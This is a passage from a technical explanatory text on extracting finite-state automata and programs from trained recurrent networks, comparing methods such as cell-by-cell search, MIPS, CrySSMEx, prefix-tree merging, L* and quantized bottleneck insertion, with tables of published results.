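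A minimized machine also reveals little about how the network arranges its states. For example, states 1 and 4 were separate regions of the latent space before they were merged. The network may also give similar vectors to states that are distinct in the smallest DFA. Michalenko and colleagues looked for groups of such states by merging the DFA's states two at a time until two groups remained. At each step, they chose the merge that let a decoder identify the resulting groups most accurately from the network's vectors. Fewer groups are easier to decode whichever states are merged, so they compared the results with random merges. A network that obeys the rule exactly must represent any two states of the smallest DFA differently, but the difference may be small or hard to decode.

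### The smallest consistent machine

Omlin and Giles call a machine consistent if it classifies every training string correctly. When several values of q give different machines, they keep the smallest consistent one.

To test the rule, they labeled training sets of several sizes with their random ten-state automaton and trained 25 networks on each set. The table gives the average errors on long random strings for the networks trained on 1,000 strings.

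| What classified the strings | Error |
|---|---|
| the networks | 4.59% |
| the smallest consistent machine from each network | 0.02% |
| the other consistent machines | 4.41% |

All the consistent machines had passed the same test on the training strings, yet the smallest made about 1/200 as many errors as the rest. The five-state machine above suggests one reason. Wrong arrows tend to stop equivalent states from being merged, so among machines that fit the data, the larger ones are more likely to contain mistakes. The experiment also favoured choosing the smallest machine, because a small automaton had produced the data. If the true rule had needed hundreds of states, this preference could have led the researchers away from it.

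The rule also needs enough training strings to eliminate machines that are small but wrong. With 100 training strings, the smallest consistent machines misclassified 38.19% of the strings of up to 15 symbols and the networks misclassified 38.09%, so the paper's claim that these machines always outperformed the networks is not quite right. With 50, the other consistent machines did slightly better than the smallest ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

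The way the search picks representatives probably explains why the extracted machine is so much better than the network. Each representative is the first vector to land in its cell, so it comes from one of the shortest strings that lead there. The network's internal states drift as strings get longer, but the search avoids this drift by restarting from these early vectors. The extracted machine then applies the behaviour of the network's first few steps to strings of any length.

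Choosing the smallest consistent machine helps to recover the grammar but makes the machine less faithful to the network. Omlin and Giles measured every error against the true automaton and did not report how often the machines agreed with their networks, but the error rates put limits on it. Whenever a machine and its network disagree, exactly one of them is right, so error rates of 0.02% for the machine and 4.59% for the network mean that they disagree on between 4.57% and 4.61% of the strings. The smallest consistent machine therefore reproduced almost none of the network's mistakes.

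The same arithmetic gives much looser bounds for the machines that the rule does not select. With an error of 4.41%, they could disagree with their networks on anywhere from 0.18% of the strings, if both made almost the same mistakes, to 9%, if they made different ones. Some of the larger machines may therefore have described the networks better than the machine the rule selected. Their extra states could be artefacts of the grid or could reflect something the networks really did.

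An analyst who wants the network's rule can still prefer small machines but check them for consistency with the network's outputs instead of the training labels. The test strings should be as long as those the network will process in use, because strings of fifteen symbols cannot rule out a machine that differs from the network only after a hundred. The analyst still needs a separate fidelity test to check whether the chosen machine matches the network.

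### Counting moves between cells

Letting one vector decide each arrow throws away most of what a large set of recorded states contains. The alternative is to count. Let n(i, x, j) be the number of times the network moved from cell i to cell j on reading symbol x. The estimated probability of that move is

P(j | i, x) = n(i, x, j) / Σₖ n(i, x, k)

where the sum runs over all the cells k that the network entered from i on the same symbol. If every vector in a cell goes to the same place, one of these probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, and the table is an ordinary transition table. Otherwise, the result is a probabilistic automaton, which gives each string a probability of acceptance instead of a verdict.

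*DeepCruiser* (2018), a method for testing recurrent networks, uses a simpler version of the same table. It divides the states with a grid and draws an arrow from one cell to another if at least one observed move goes from the first to the second, without recording which symbol caused the move. If one string takes the network from cell P to cell Q, and another takes it from Q to R, the resulting model contains the path P, Q, R, even if no string ever produced it. Counting the moves shows which arrows are common and which are rare.

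These probabilities are easy to misread. Suppose the no-000 network's states are divided too coarsely, so that "one 0 just now" and "two 0s just now" share a cell M. The analyst runs random strings in which 0 and 1 are equally likely. The network is in the first situation twice as often as in the second, because only half of the single 0s are followed by another 0. So when it reads a 0 in M, it stays in M two times out of three and otherwise moves to the rejecting cell.

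From these counts, the automaton gives 00 a one-in-three chance of rejection and 000 a five-in-nine chance, whereas the network always accepts 00 and always rejects 000. The network is deterministic, and the probabilities reflect uncertainty about which of the two situations it is in. They also depend on the choice of strings. If the analyst used only strings that obey the rule, the resulting table would allow any number of 0s in a row.

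Small counts are another source of error. If a cell has ten recorded moves on some symbol, a move with a true probability of one in four will be missing from the table about 6% of the time.

Counting makes more sense when the sequences are random and the network has learned to predict them. The analyst can then estimate the joint probability P(j, x | i), the chance that the next symbol is x and the network moves to cell j, given that it is in cell i. These probabilities have the same form as those that define a hidden Markov model, with cells in place of hidden states. However, counts reflect the symbol frequencies in the data. To describe the network's predictions instead, the analyst has to average them over the vectors in the cell.

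### From tables to formulas

Some tasks have a short rule but need a very long transition table. Suppose a network reads a list of integers and outputs the running total. Each total is a separate state, because two different totals will still differ after the same further input. The table therefore needs a row for every total, and one built from a sample has no rows for totals larger than those in the sample, while the rule "add the new number to the old total" covers them all.

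In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) present MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a system that looks for rules of this kind and writes them out as short Python programs. It starts from a recurrent network of the form h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)) and y(t) = g(h(t)), where h is the latent state, y is the output, and f and g are small feed-forward networks. To choose this network, MIPS searches over network sizes, with five random starts at each size, for the smallest network that reaches 100% accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 samples.

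MIPS next rewrites the weights in a simpler form. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. If f has the form Wh + Vx + b, for example, MIPS can replace every latent state h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, without changing the outputs, as long as it also replaces W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV and b with Ab, and corrects the first layer of g to match. It chooses A so that most entries of W become zero, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. The rounding alters the network slightly, so the method is not strictly post hoc.

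MIPS then clusters the latent states and looks for a pattern in the positions of the clusters. The clusters may represent bits. In a network trained to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded vectors formed four tight clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS starts without a mapping from clusters to pairs of bits, so it tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

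The other possibility is an integer lattice, a regular grid of points that can be stretched, skewed and shifted. In one dimension, suppose the clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the points are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value 3 never came up in the data, but the lattice places it at 4.7. This is the main difference from an ordinary division into cells, where labels are only names and can't be used to locate states outside the sample.

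Once the states are bits or integers, f and g become lookup tables, and the last step is to find a formula for each table. For bits, MIPS returns the shortest correct formula among its candidates. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value, up to a fixed length (six symbols in the preprint by Michaud and colleagues).

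For binary addition, the four states and four possible pairs of input bits give a table with 16 entries. MIPS reduced it to two formulas. If c and d are the two input bits and b is the carry from the previous position, then

output bit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. This is the method of addition that children learn at school, in base two. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for checking mathematical proofs about programs, to show that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies to the program. The network had been tested only on lists of a fixed length.

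The choice of coordinates greatly affects how readable the program is. From a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without the rewriting step produced a program with five variables, starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates that mixed the variables together. A reader would not recognize the task from this program. With the rewriting step, MIPS produced a readable program for the same task, which stores the last five numbers, moves each one along by one place when a new number arrives, and adds them up.

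#### What MIPS solved

The benchmark had 62 tasks, each of which required turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. A task counted as solved only if the program MIPS extracted was 100% accurate. Michaud and colleagues had removed any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so each failure means that MIPS could not extract a correct program from a network that had passed its tests. MIPS solved 32 tasks, and its success varied with the kind of formula the task required.

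| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved | Example solved | Example failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 18 | 17 | sum of the last five numbers | motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | binary addition | parity of the last four bits |
| other integer formulas | 27 | 5 | absolute difference of two numbers | running total modulo 4 |
| beyond the method's expected reach | 2 | 0 | none | detecting palindromes |

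In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. For each task, the language model received only one pair of ten-number lists and had three attempts. Michaud and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that the two approaches complement each other.

MIPS did very well on linear tasks and poorly on most others, and a lack of finite structure cannot explain all the failures. The running total modulo 4 has four possible values, so a DFA-style table for it needs only four states. Yet MIPS found a program for the total modulo 3 but not for any modulus from 4 to 8, probably because it had difficulty finding the lattice or the formula. Parity of the last four bits needs 16 states, which can be matched to four-bit codes in 21 trillion ways. That may be why MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not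 the last four.

Michaud and colleagues name two main causes of failure. The first is noise and non-linearity. The states almost form a lattice, but MIPS gives a few of them the wrong integer, and then no short formula fits the whole table. This happened in the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person could ignore the few bad entries and guess the rule, but the search accepts only formulas that fit exactly. An ordinary transition table would have tolerated these errors better, since a wrong entry affects only the strings that use it.

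The second cause is that a network can compute with continuous quantities. MIPS failed for this reason on the three tasks that require finding the number that has appeared most often so far. Michaud and colleagues suggest giving the programs floating-point variables, the standard computer representation of real numbers, so that MIPS would no longer have to convert a continuously varying state into a bit or an integer.

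## Correcting the machine by splitting and merging states

Minimization cannot repair a cell that mixes non-equivalent histories, but the fault leaves a trace in the recorded transitions, which the analyst can use to correct the division. Take again the cell M, which holds the no-000 network's states for both "one 0 just now" and "two 0s just now". Cell A holds the states for "no 0 since the start or the last 1" and D those for "000 has occurred":

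| Prefix | Cell | Next cell on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | M |
| 10 | M | M |
| 100 | M | D |

M leads to both itself and D on a 0, so the machine is no longer deterministic. A common shortcut is to keep only the more frequent successor. M itself is the more frequent one on random strings, so a machine built this way never reaches D and accepts every string.

A better repair is to split M, though one split can expose another conflict. Suppose the rule forbids four 0s in a row and M holds the states for one, two and three 0s. The first split separates the state for three 0s, because only that state leads to rejection on the next 0. The rest of M then has two possible successors on a 0, itself and the new cell, so it needs a second split. Minimization by hand uses the same logic to divide the rows of a table. Here the analyst has to draw a boundary through the latent space, and that boundary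 should also put new vectors on the correct side.

### Splitting until no conflict remains

CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) automates this repair. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe the following variant in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*.

1. Put all the recorded latent states in one cell.
2. Build a machine by counting the moves between cells.
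3. Find the cells with conflicts. If a cell's vectors give different outputs, label each vector with its output. If they agree on the output but not on the next cell, pick the input symbol whose result is least certain and label each vector with the cell it leads to.
4. Split each of these cells so that vectors with different labels end up apart.
5. Merge cells that behave alike, and return to step 2 unless the machine is deterministic.

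Step 5 is harder than ordinary minimization because a sample may contain no move from a given cell on a given symbol. CrySSMEx counts two cells as equivalent if no recorded continuation distinguishes them. When data are missing, cell P can be equivalent to cell Q, and Q to cell R, even though P and R differ. This variant merges all three anyway. Jacobsson and colleagues warn that a single cell with no recorded outgoing moves would therefore collapse the whole machine into one state, although this did not happen in their experiments.

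They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in a language of 30 words. The weights into and within the recurrent layer were random, and training changed only the later layers, so training could not have gathered the latent states into clusters. The analysis used 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The first round of splits produced five states, one for each class of word the network could predict: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" and end of sentence. This machine did not track whether the subject was singular or plural, so after "that" it could move to either kind of verb. The next round produced seven states, with "boy" and "man" leading to a different state from "boys" and "men".

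The five-state machine also had a small chance of ending the sentence too early when "woman" was the second noun, as in "boys that see woman". The network never made a grammatical error on these sentences, so the mistake came from the coarse division, but an analyst who stopped at five states would have attributed the mistake to the network.

Determinism is a weak test of success because it covers only the recorded transitions, and a machine that gave every recorded vector its own cell would pass it. The merging step keeps the machine small. In a network with chaotic dynamics, longer strings can keep producing new conflicts no matter how often the analyst splits states.

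### Transducers for real words

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) combine K-means with splitting and test the result on natural language instead of small artificial grammars. A transducer is a finite-state machine that writes output as it reads, so it can turn "run", with tags for third person, singular and present, into "runs". They wanted to build accurate transducers, not to explain an existing network, so they trained their own simple recurrent networks, with a penalty on large weight matrices that encourages the latent states to settle around fixed points.

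After training, the method clusters the latent states with K-means and looks for cells where the same input symbol leads to different outputs or different next cells. If at least two of these alternatives occur more often than a chosen threshold, a classifier splits the cell between them. The method then rechecks the cells that lead into the divided one, since they may now have conflicts too. It drops alternatives below the threshold as noise, because one odd example in real data could otherwise force a split.

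To fill gaps in the table, Ginn and colleagues also ran the network on artificial strings and used its own predictions as outputs. Leaving these strings out lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation data they checked.

The table compares the transducers with those from OSTIA, an older algorithm that merges states without a neural network. A word counts as correct only if the whole output matches, and the averages give every language equal weight.

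| Task | Languages | Range of accuracy | Average | OSTIA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inflecting a word | 22 | 38% to 99% | 76% | 16% |
| turning spelling into pronunciation | 15 | 6% to 60% | 33% | 6% |
| modernizing historical spelling | 7 | 21% to 80% | about 50% | 44% |

On inflection, transducers written by hand by linguistics students averaged 90% accuracy. The automatic ones matched them on Cebuano and Tajik, though the Tajik test had only 16 words. The automatic transducers are much harder to read. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, while the handwritten one has 30.

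The poor pronunciation scores show a limit of splitting. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but the network has to choose a sound before it reads the next letter. At that point it has read the same input for both words, so its latent states are identical and no boundary can separate them. Ginn and colleagues suggest delaying the output or using a network that also reads from right to left.

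All these scores measure accuracy, not fidelity.

### Merging nodes in a tree of prefixes

Merrill and Tsilivis instead start with too many states and merge them. They run the network on a set of strings and build a tree with one node for every prefix, labelled with the network's output for that prefix. The tree reproduces those outputs exactly but doesn't cover any other string, and merging nodes extends it by creating loops. In the no-000 example, merging the node for 1 with the node for the empty string produces an arrow from that state to itself, so the machine can now read any number of 1s.

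The method merges two nodes if the network gives them the same verdict and their latent states u and v point in nearly the same direction:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) > 1 − κ

Merrill and Tsilivis usually set κ to 0.01. This suits a tanh network with large weights, whose units are almost always close to −1 or 1. If two state vectors with d such units differ in one unit, their cosine is (d − 2)/d. The networks had 100 units, so the cosine would be 0.98, which is below the merging threshold of 1 − κ = 0.99, and the two states stay separate. If κ is too large, the method merges states that should stay separate. With κ = 0.5 on the second Tomita grammar (repetitions of 10), the machine accepted only the empty string. A κ that is too small leaves redundant states, which minimization removes afterwards.

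For each Tomita grammar, they built trees from five samples of 300 strings of length 10. On grammars 1 to 6, every sample led to the correct machine. On grammar 7, the machines agreed with the network on 99.6% of test strings on average, and three of the five were exactly right. A K-means version with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six grammars, but scored only 57% on the seventh, where it produced a machine with a single state. It may have failed because it settled conflicts by majority vote, as in the example with cell M, but they did not test this.

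The method also revealed a change in the networks that did not show in their accuracy. All of them reached 100% on the development strings within one or two passes through the training data. As training continued, the number of states left after merging tended to fall on grammars 1 to 6, apart from some sudden jumps. For grammar 6, correct extraction required far fewer strings from a network after 20 passes than from the same network after two. So training past convergence compresses the state space by moving latent states for equivalent histories closer together, even though the verdicts stay the same. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that growing weights push the units towards −1 and 1. In practice, a failed extraction may mean that the network needs more training, even if it already passes every test.

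### L* and the search for counterexamples

L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, is an algorithm that learns a DFA from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target language contains a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, which is a string that the machine misclassifies. If the language is regular and the replies are correct, L* always ends with the smallest DFA for that language.

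The algorithm keeps a table with a prefix for each row and an ending for each column. For the no-000 rule, it begins by learning that the language contains the empty string, 0 and 1, and it proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything. Suppose the reply is the counterexample 000. One version of L* then adds the endings of that string as columns and fills in the table with more membership queries:

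| Prefix | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows are all different, so the next proposal has four states. To find the arrows, L* also fills in a row for each of these prefixes followed by one more symbol. The row for 01, for example, is identical to the row for the empty string, so reading a 1 after a 0 leads back to the start. The result is the correct machine. The columns are continuations, so L* tests directly whether histories are equivalent, without relying on the distance between vectors.

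Weiss and colleagues use the trained network to answer the queries. For a membership query, they run the string through the network and check whether it accepts. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can run every string. Random testing is one option, but it may take a very long time to find a mistake if the proposed machine is nearly right.

They solve this by building a second machine from a coarse division of the latent space, using the cell-by-cell search of Omlin and Giles. The program explores this machine and the L* proposal in parallel, and records which state of the proposal goes with each cell. If the network and the proposal classify a string differently, the string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.

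The other possible conflict is that one cell corresponds to two states of the proposal. Suppose 0 and 00 land in the same cell, while the four-state proposal keeps them apart. Adding a 0 to each string distinguishes the two states, because the proposal accepts 00 and rejects 000. The program therefore runs 00 and 000 through the network. If the network also accepts 00 and rejects 000, the proposal is right and the cell is too large, so the program splits it. Otherwise, at least one of the strings is a counterexample to the proposal. Every disagreement therefore improves either the proposal or the division into cells, depending on the network's outputs.

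To split a cell, the program fits a support vector machine, a classifier designed to leave a wide margin on both sides of its boundary. Each split after the first adds one cell. The first split cuts the space along the ten units where the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells, because two machines that are both too simple can agree by accident. The program also starts with one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

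This design guarantees that the final machine has no more states than the network's behaviour requires, because L* adds a state only when actual strings show that one is needed. The machine may still be incomplete, since the proposal and the second machine can match each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment on a language that needs five states, the program accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

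Results on small languages were otherwise good. The method extracted the correct machine from each of seven GRUs, one for each Tomita grammar, in under two seconds. Wang and colleagues never extracted the correct machine for grammars 5 and 6 when they applied K-means to GRUs, although their networks were different. In 54 further experiments on random regular languages, with a 30-second limit, the extraction finished and matched the target language exactly 36 times.

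### Networks that passed their tests

The method also found mistakes that large test sets had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained the three networks below on 20,000 to 40,000 strings. The networks reached 100% accuracy on those strings and on 2,000 separate test strings. The researchers then ran each extraction for 400 seconds.

| What the strings should be | Strings the network wrongly accepts | States in the last machine |
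|---|---|---|
| simple email addresses | 25.net, 5x.nem | 134 |
| 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere between | aca11, blw11 | 118 |
| short lists in the JSON data format | [0,F and [S, | 441 |

On the email network, the program found the counterexample 25.net in 1.6 seconds. Random testing found none in 400 seconds, apart from the one that Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. On the network for 1 to 5, L* proposed the correct machine for the true language after 9.5 seconds. An analyst who wanted only the grammar could have stopped there. The program kept searching and about 85 seconds later found that the network accepts aca11.

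Omlin and Giles's preference for the smallest consistent machine tends to remove errors of this kind. L* treats the network's classifications as correct, so it builds the errors into the machine. This makes the machine hard to read, since few people could follow one with 118 states. The 118-state machine matched its network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings, but the 134-state email machine did little better than guessing on the training strings. A long extraction can thus show that a network has not learned the intended rule without giving a usable account of what it learned instead. For the 1-to-5 network, the early machine plus a list of exceptions may be a more useful description than the final machine.

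Weiss and colleagues also tried correctly nested brackets, which no finite machine can check to unlimited depth. With each counterexample, L* added one more level of nesting to its machine. In 400 seconds the machines for a GRU and an LSTM reached a depth of eight, while random testing reached two and three. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced machines that only roughly resembled the rule to depth three. Late in the GRU run, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified more than 44,000 training strings without error.

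### Cheaper splits and weighted machines

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the support vector machine with a formula. If the latent states h₁ and h₂ need different cells, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them:

z · x + b = 0, where z = h₂ − h₁ and b = −z · (h₁ + h₂)/2

The sign of z · x + b determines which side of the boundary a vector x falls on. In the constructed example from the discussion of K-means, the prefixes 10 and 100 gave the states (0.45, 0.80) and (0.90, 0.80). The formula gives z = (0.45, 0) and b ≈ −0.304, so the boundary is where the first unit equals 0.675. This boundary also puts the states after 110 and 1100 on the correct sides. The method requires no fitting, but the boundary depends on only two vectors, regardless of the shape of the rest of the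 cell.

The tests used one LSTM and one GRU, each with 16 units, for each of 27 regular languages. The extracted machine's agreement with its network was perfect to two decimal places for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. With a limit of ten seconds, 16 of the 54 extractions finished early, compared with nine for the version that used support vector machines. Most runs of both versions took the full ten seconds, so the gain in speed is clearest on the simplest languages.

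Some of the extracted machines faithfully reproduced networks that were wrong. On Tomita grammar 5, which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, both networks classified only 83% of the strings correctly, and half of the strings they accepted did not belong to the language. A network that accepted every string of even length would get exactly these scores on strings of up to 15 symbols. That rule needs only two states, but the extracted machines have four, so the networks may have learned something slightly different.

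A DFA gives only a verdict, whereas many networks output a probability or a score. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, extend the approach to weighted automata. Such a machine has a starting vector α, a matrix A for each symbol and a final vector β, and it gives the string x₁x₂…xₙ the weight

α A(x₁) A(x₂) … A(xₙ) β

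After each symbol, the machine's configuration is a list of numbers instead of a single state, so a map from cells to states no longer works. Okudono and colleagues use regression to predict this configuration from the network's latent state. They use the prediction to guide the search towards strings on which the network and the machine are likely to disagree. An extension of L* then revises the machine using any counterexamples this search finds.

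### Access, queries and alphabets

CrySSMEx and state merging can work from a fixed set of recorded strings, as long as the record includes the latent states and the network's outputs. L* chooses its own strings, so the analyst must be able to run the network on any input. The L* table needs only the network's verdicts, so the algorithm can also be used on other architectures, including transformers. The analyst can use the latent states to search for counterexamples more effectively than by random testing.

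L* has to fill in a larger table as the alphabet grows. A proposal with n states over k symbols needs a row for the empty string and one for every state followed by every symbol. With m columns, the table has m(nk + 1) entries. The four-state machine for the no-000 rule needs 3 × 9 = 27. Email addresses use 38 symbols, so a machine with 134 states needs 5,093 entries for each column. Experiments by Weiss and colleagues on five-state languages suggest that a larger alphabet can make extraction much harder. With three symbols, extraction from 50-unit LSTMs took 2.9 seconds on average and gave machines with five or six states. With five symbols, all three runs hit the 30-second limit and left machines with 59 to 115 states. But 500-unit LSTMs gave five-state machines with either alphabet, so extraction also depends on how the network has learned the language.

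A large alphabet causes a different problem for the other methods. CrySSMEx has to observe a move from every cell on every symbol, or the machine has gaps. State merging relies on strings that share prefixes or lead to similar latent states. With two symbols there are only 2,047 prefixes of up to ten symbols, so 300 strings cover many of them, but with 38 symbols the same number of strings would cover almost none. Merrill and Tsilivis leave larger alphabets and state spaces to future work.

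### Clustering compared with L*

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) made the largest direct comparison in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MI-RNNs on the seven Tomita grammars and four Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of two, three, six or eight kinds. With ten random starts per configuration, they trained 3,200 or 3,600 networks in all (the paper gives both figures).

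For clustering, they used K-means and self-organizing maps, a related method that arranges its centres on a grid. They extracted five machines of increasing size from each network and kept the one that did best on a validation set. For L*, they followed Weiss and colleagues. They measured stability as the standard deviation of the machines' test accuracy over the ten starts.

| Test | L* | Clustering |
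|---|---|---|
| accuracy on Tomita grammars, fully trained networks | similar | similar |
| size of machine for grammar 5 (correct size: 4) | sometimes over 200 states | under 10 states for most starts |
| Tomita networks stopped at about 85% accuracy | no valid machine from LSTMs and GRUs on grammars 3 and 7 | relatively stable |
| standard deviation on Dyck languages, GRUs and MI-RNNs | often 16 to 22 points | 5 to 15 points |
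| standard deviation on Dyck languages, second-order networks | 0.5 to 3 points | 0.5 to 3 points |

Clustering gave less variable results than L* when the network was imperfect or the language was not regular. On the Dyck languages, many of the machines L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Dave and colleagues also found that L* depended heavily on its initial counterexamples. The network's architecture mattered as much as the extraction method, since both methods gave steady results on second-order networks.

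The comparison favours clustering in two respects. Clustering had five attempts per network, with the best chosen on validation data, while L* had one. More importantly, the scores measure accuracy against the true language rather than agreement with the network. On Tomita grammar 6, the trained networks' own accuracy varied between starts, with standard deviations of 16 points for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs and 26 for MI-RNNs. A faithful method should reproduce that variation, so a method can look more stable because it hides real differences between networks. Likewise, a 200-state machine may accurately describe a network that learned a four-state grammar imperfectly, even though it describes the grammar itself badly. The study gives good reason to use clustering to recover a simple grammar from an imperfect network. Deciding which method describes the networks better would require comparing each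 machine's classifications with those of the network it was extracted from.

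## Inserting a discrete layer into the network

Even if an extracted machine agrees with its network on every test string, the network may not use anything like the machine's states, because it still computes with its full vectors rather than the labels the analyst gives them. The analyst can make the network compute with discrete states by inserting a discrete bottleneck, a layer that lets only quantized states pass. If the network still works and no information can bypass the layer, the discrete states hold everything the network needs for the task. But inserting the layer changes the network, slightly in some methods and thoroughly in others.

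Some recent work summarizes a language model's activations with discrete codes but leaves the model unchanged, so it never computes with the codes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses blocks of a transformer's activations into single codes, which makes it practical to measure how much information one block carries about another. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a codebook to reconstruct a model's higher-layer activations from its lower-layer ones.

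### Quantized Bottleneck Insertion

The smallest change to the network itself is to add a discrete layer after training and adjust the weights only if performance drops. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed this method for recurrent networks that play games. Such a network, called a policy, receives an observation at each step, such as an image of the screen, and uses it to update its latent state and choose an action. The method extracts a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has an output (here an action) instead of an accept-or-reject label. The machine also needs a finite alphabet, or set of possible inputs, so the method quantizes the observations as well as the latent states.

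1. Run the trained policy, and record its latent states and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the latent states and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input in a middle layer and then reconstructs the input from that code. Here, each unit in the middle layer rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that each latent state and each set of features passes through its code before the network uses it.
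4. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network on the recorded games to match the original policy's probabilities for each action.
5. Run the combined network, tabulate the transitions between codes, and minimize the machine. Observations that have the same effect in every state also merge.

If E is the encoder and D the decoder, the inserted layer computes

b(x) = D(round(E(x)))

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training cannot adjust the encoder. Koul and colleagues use the standard workaround, a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the rounding were not there.

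A code with 4 units has 3⁴ = 81 possible values, and one with 64 units has more than 10³⁰. As with a grid, only the codes that the network visits become states. But here the network runs on the reconstructed vectors, so it loses any distinction that the code loses.

### Tasks with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on three synthetic tasks. In each, the environment moves between four hidden modes, and the policy must choose the action that matches the current mode. In Amnesia, the policy can choose correctly from the current observation alone. In Blind, the observations carry no information, so the policy has to count steps. Tracker requires both observations and memory. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes, and a score of 1 is perfect.

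| Task | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning if needed | States before minimization | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 0.98 to 1 | 1 | 6 to 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 0.78 to 1 | 1 | 12 to 13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 1 | 23 to 91 | 10, or 50 in one case | 4 |

The paper lists one Blind machine with 5 states before minimization and 10 after, which is impossible, so the table omits the 5. Every machine was the correct minimal machine except the one with 50 states, which came from the smallest codes. That policy still scored perfectly with either autoencoder alone, so the failure came from the two reconstruction errors adding up.

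The seven Tomita grammars gave similar results. With 16-unit codes, the method extracted the correct machine for every grammar except the sixth, where the network was only 99% accurate and the machine had 11 states instead of 3. For grammar 5, the network used 316 codes, which minimization merged into the correct four states. K-means with at most 15 cells had failed on a GRU trained on this grammar, and this network was also a GRU, so a finer division may help, though the networks and their training also differed. With 8-unit codes, the machine for grammar 5 had 115 states and was only 96% accurate.

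### Six Atari games

For the Atari games, nobody knew in advance what the machines should look like. Koul and colleagues again tried four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning if needed | States before minimization | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373 to 383 | 3 to 4 | 10 to 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
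| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26 to 49 | 24 to 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 to 98 | 97 to 100 | 1,173 to 2,621 | 13 to 14 | 79 to 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25 to 85 | 377 to 423 | 1,583 to 1,898 | 8 to 11 | 27 to 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365 to 520 | 1,040 to 1,430 | 1,495 to 1,931 | 6 to 12 | 27 to 35 |

The scores after insertion show how well the original weights work with quantized states. The score drops by one point in Pong and by about nine-tenths in Breakout, where fine-tuning brings it back to only about half of the original. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstruct poorly. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the altered network never does. A state that occurs once a game adds little to the average reconstruction error that an autoencoder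 is trained to minimize, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it poorly even if half the score depends on it.

The small machines seemed to show how each policy used memory. In the Pong machine, the observation alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation, so these policies ignore the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up, while the Bowling policy performs an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. The other three machines use both memory and observations.

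### Which states and observations matter

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in a follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, that minimization had hidden how the policies work. One of their Boxing machines has 1,274 states before minimization, each with only one recorded successor, so the policy goes through the same sequence in every game, whatever is on the screen. After minimization, the machine has 19 states, and in all of them the next state depends on the observation.

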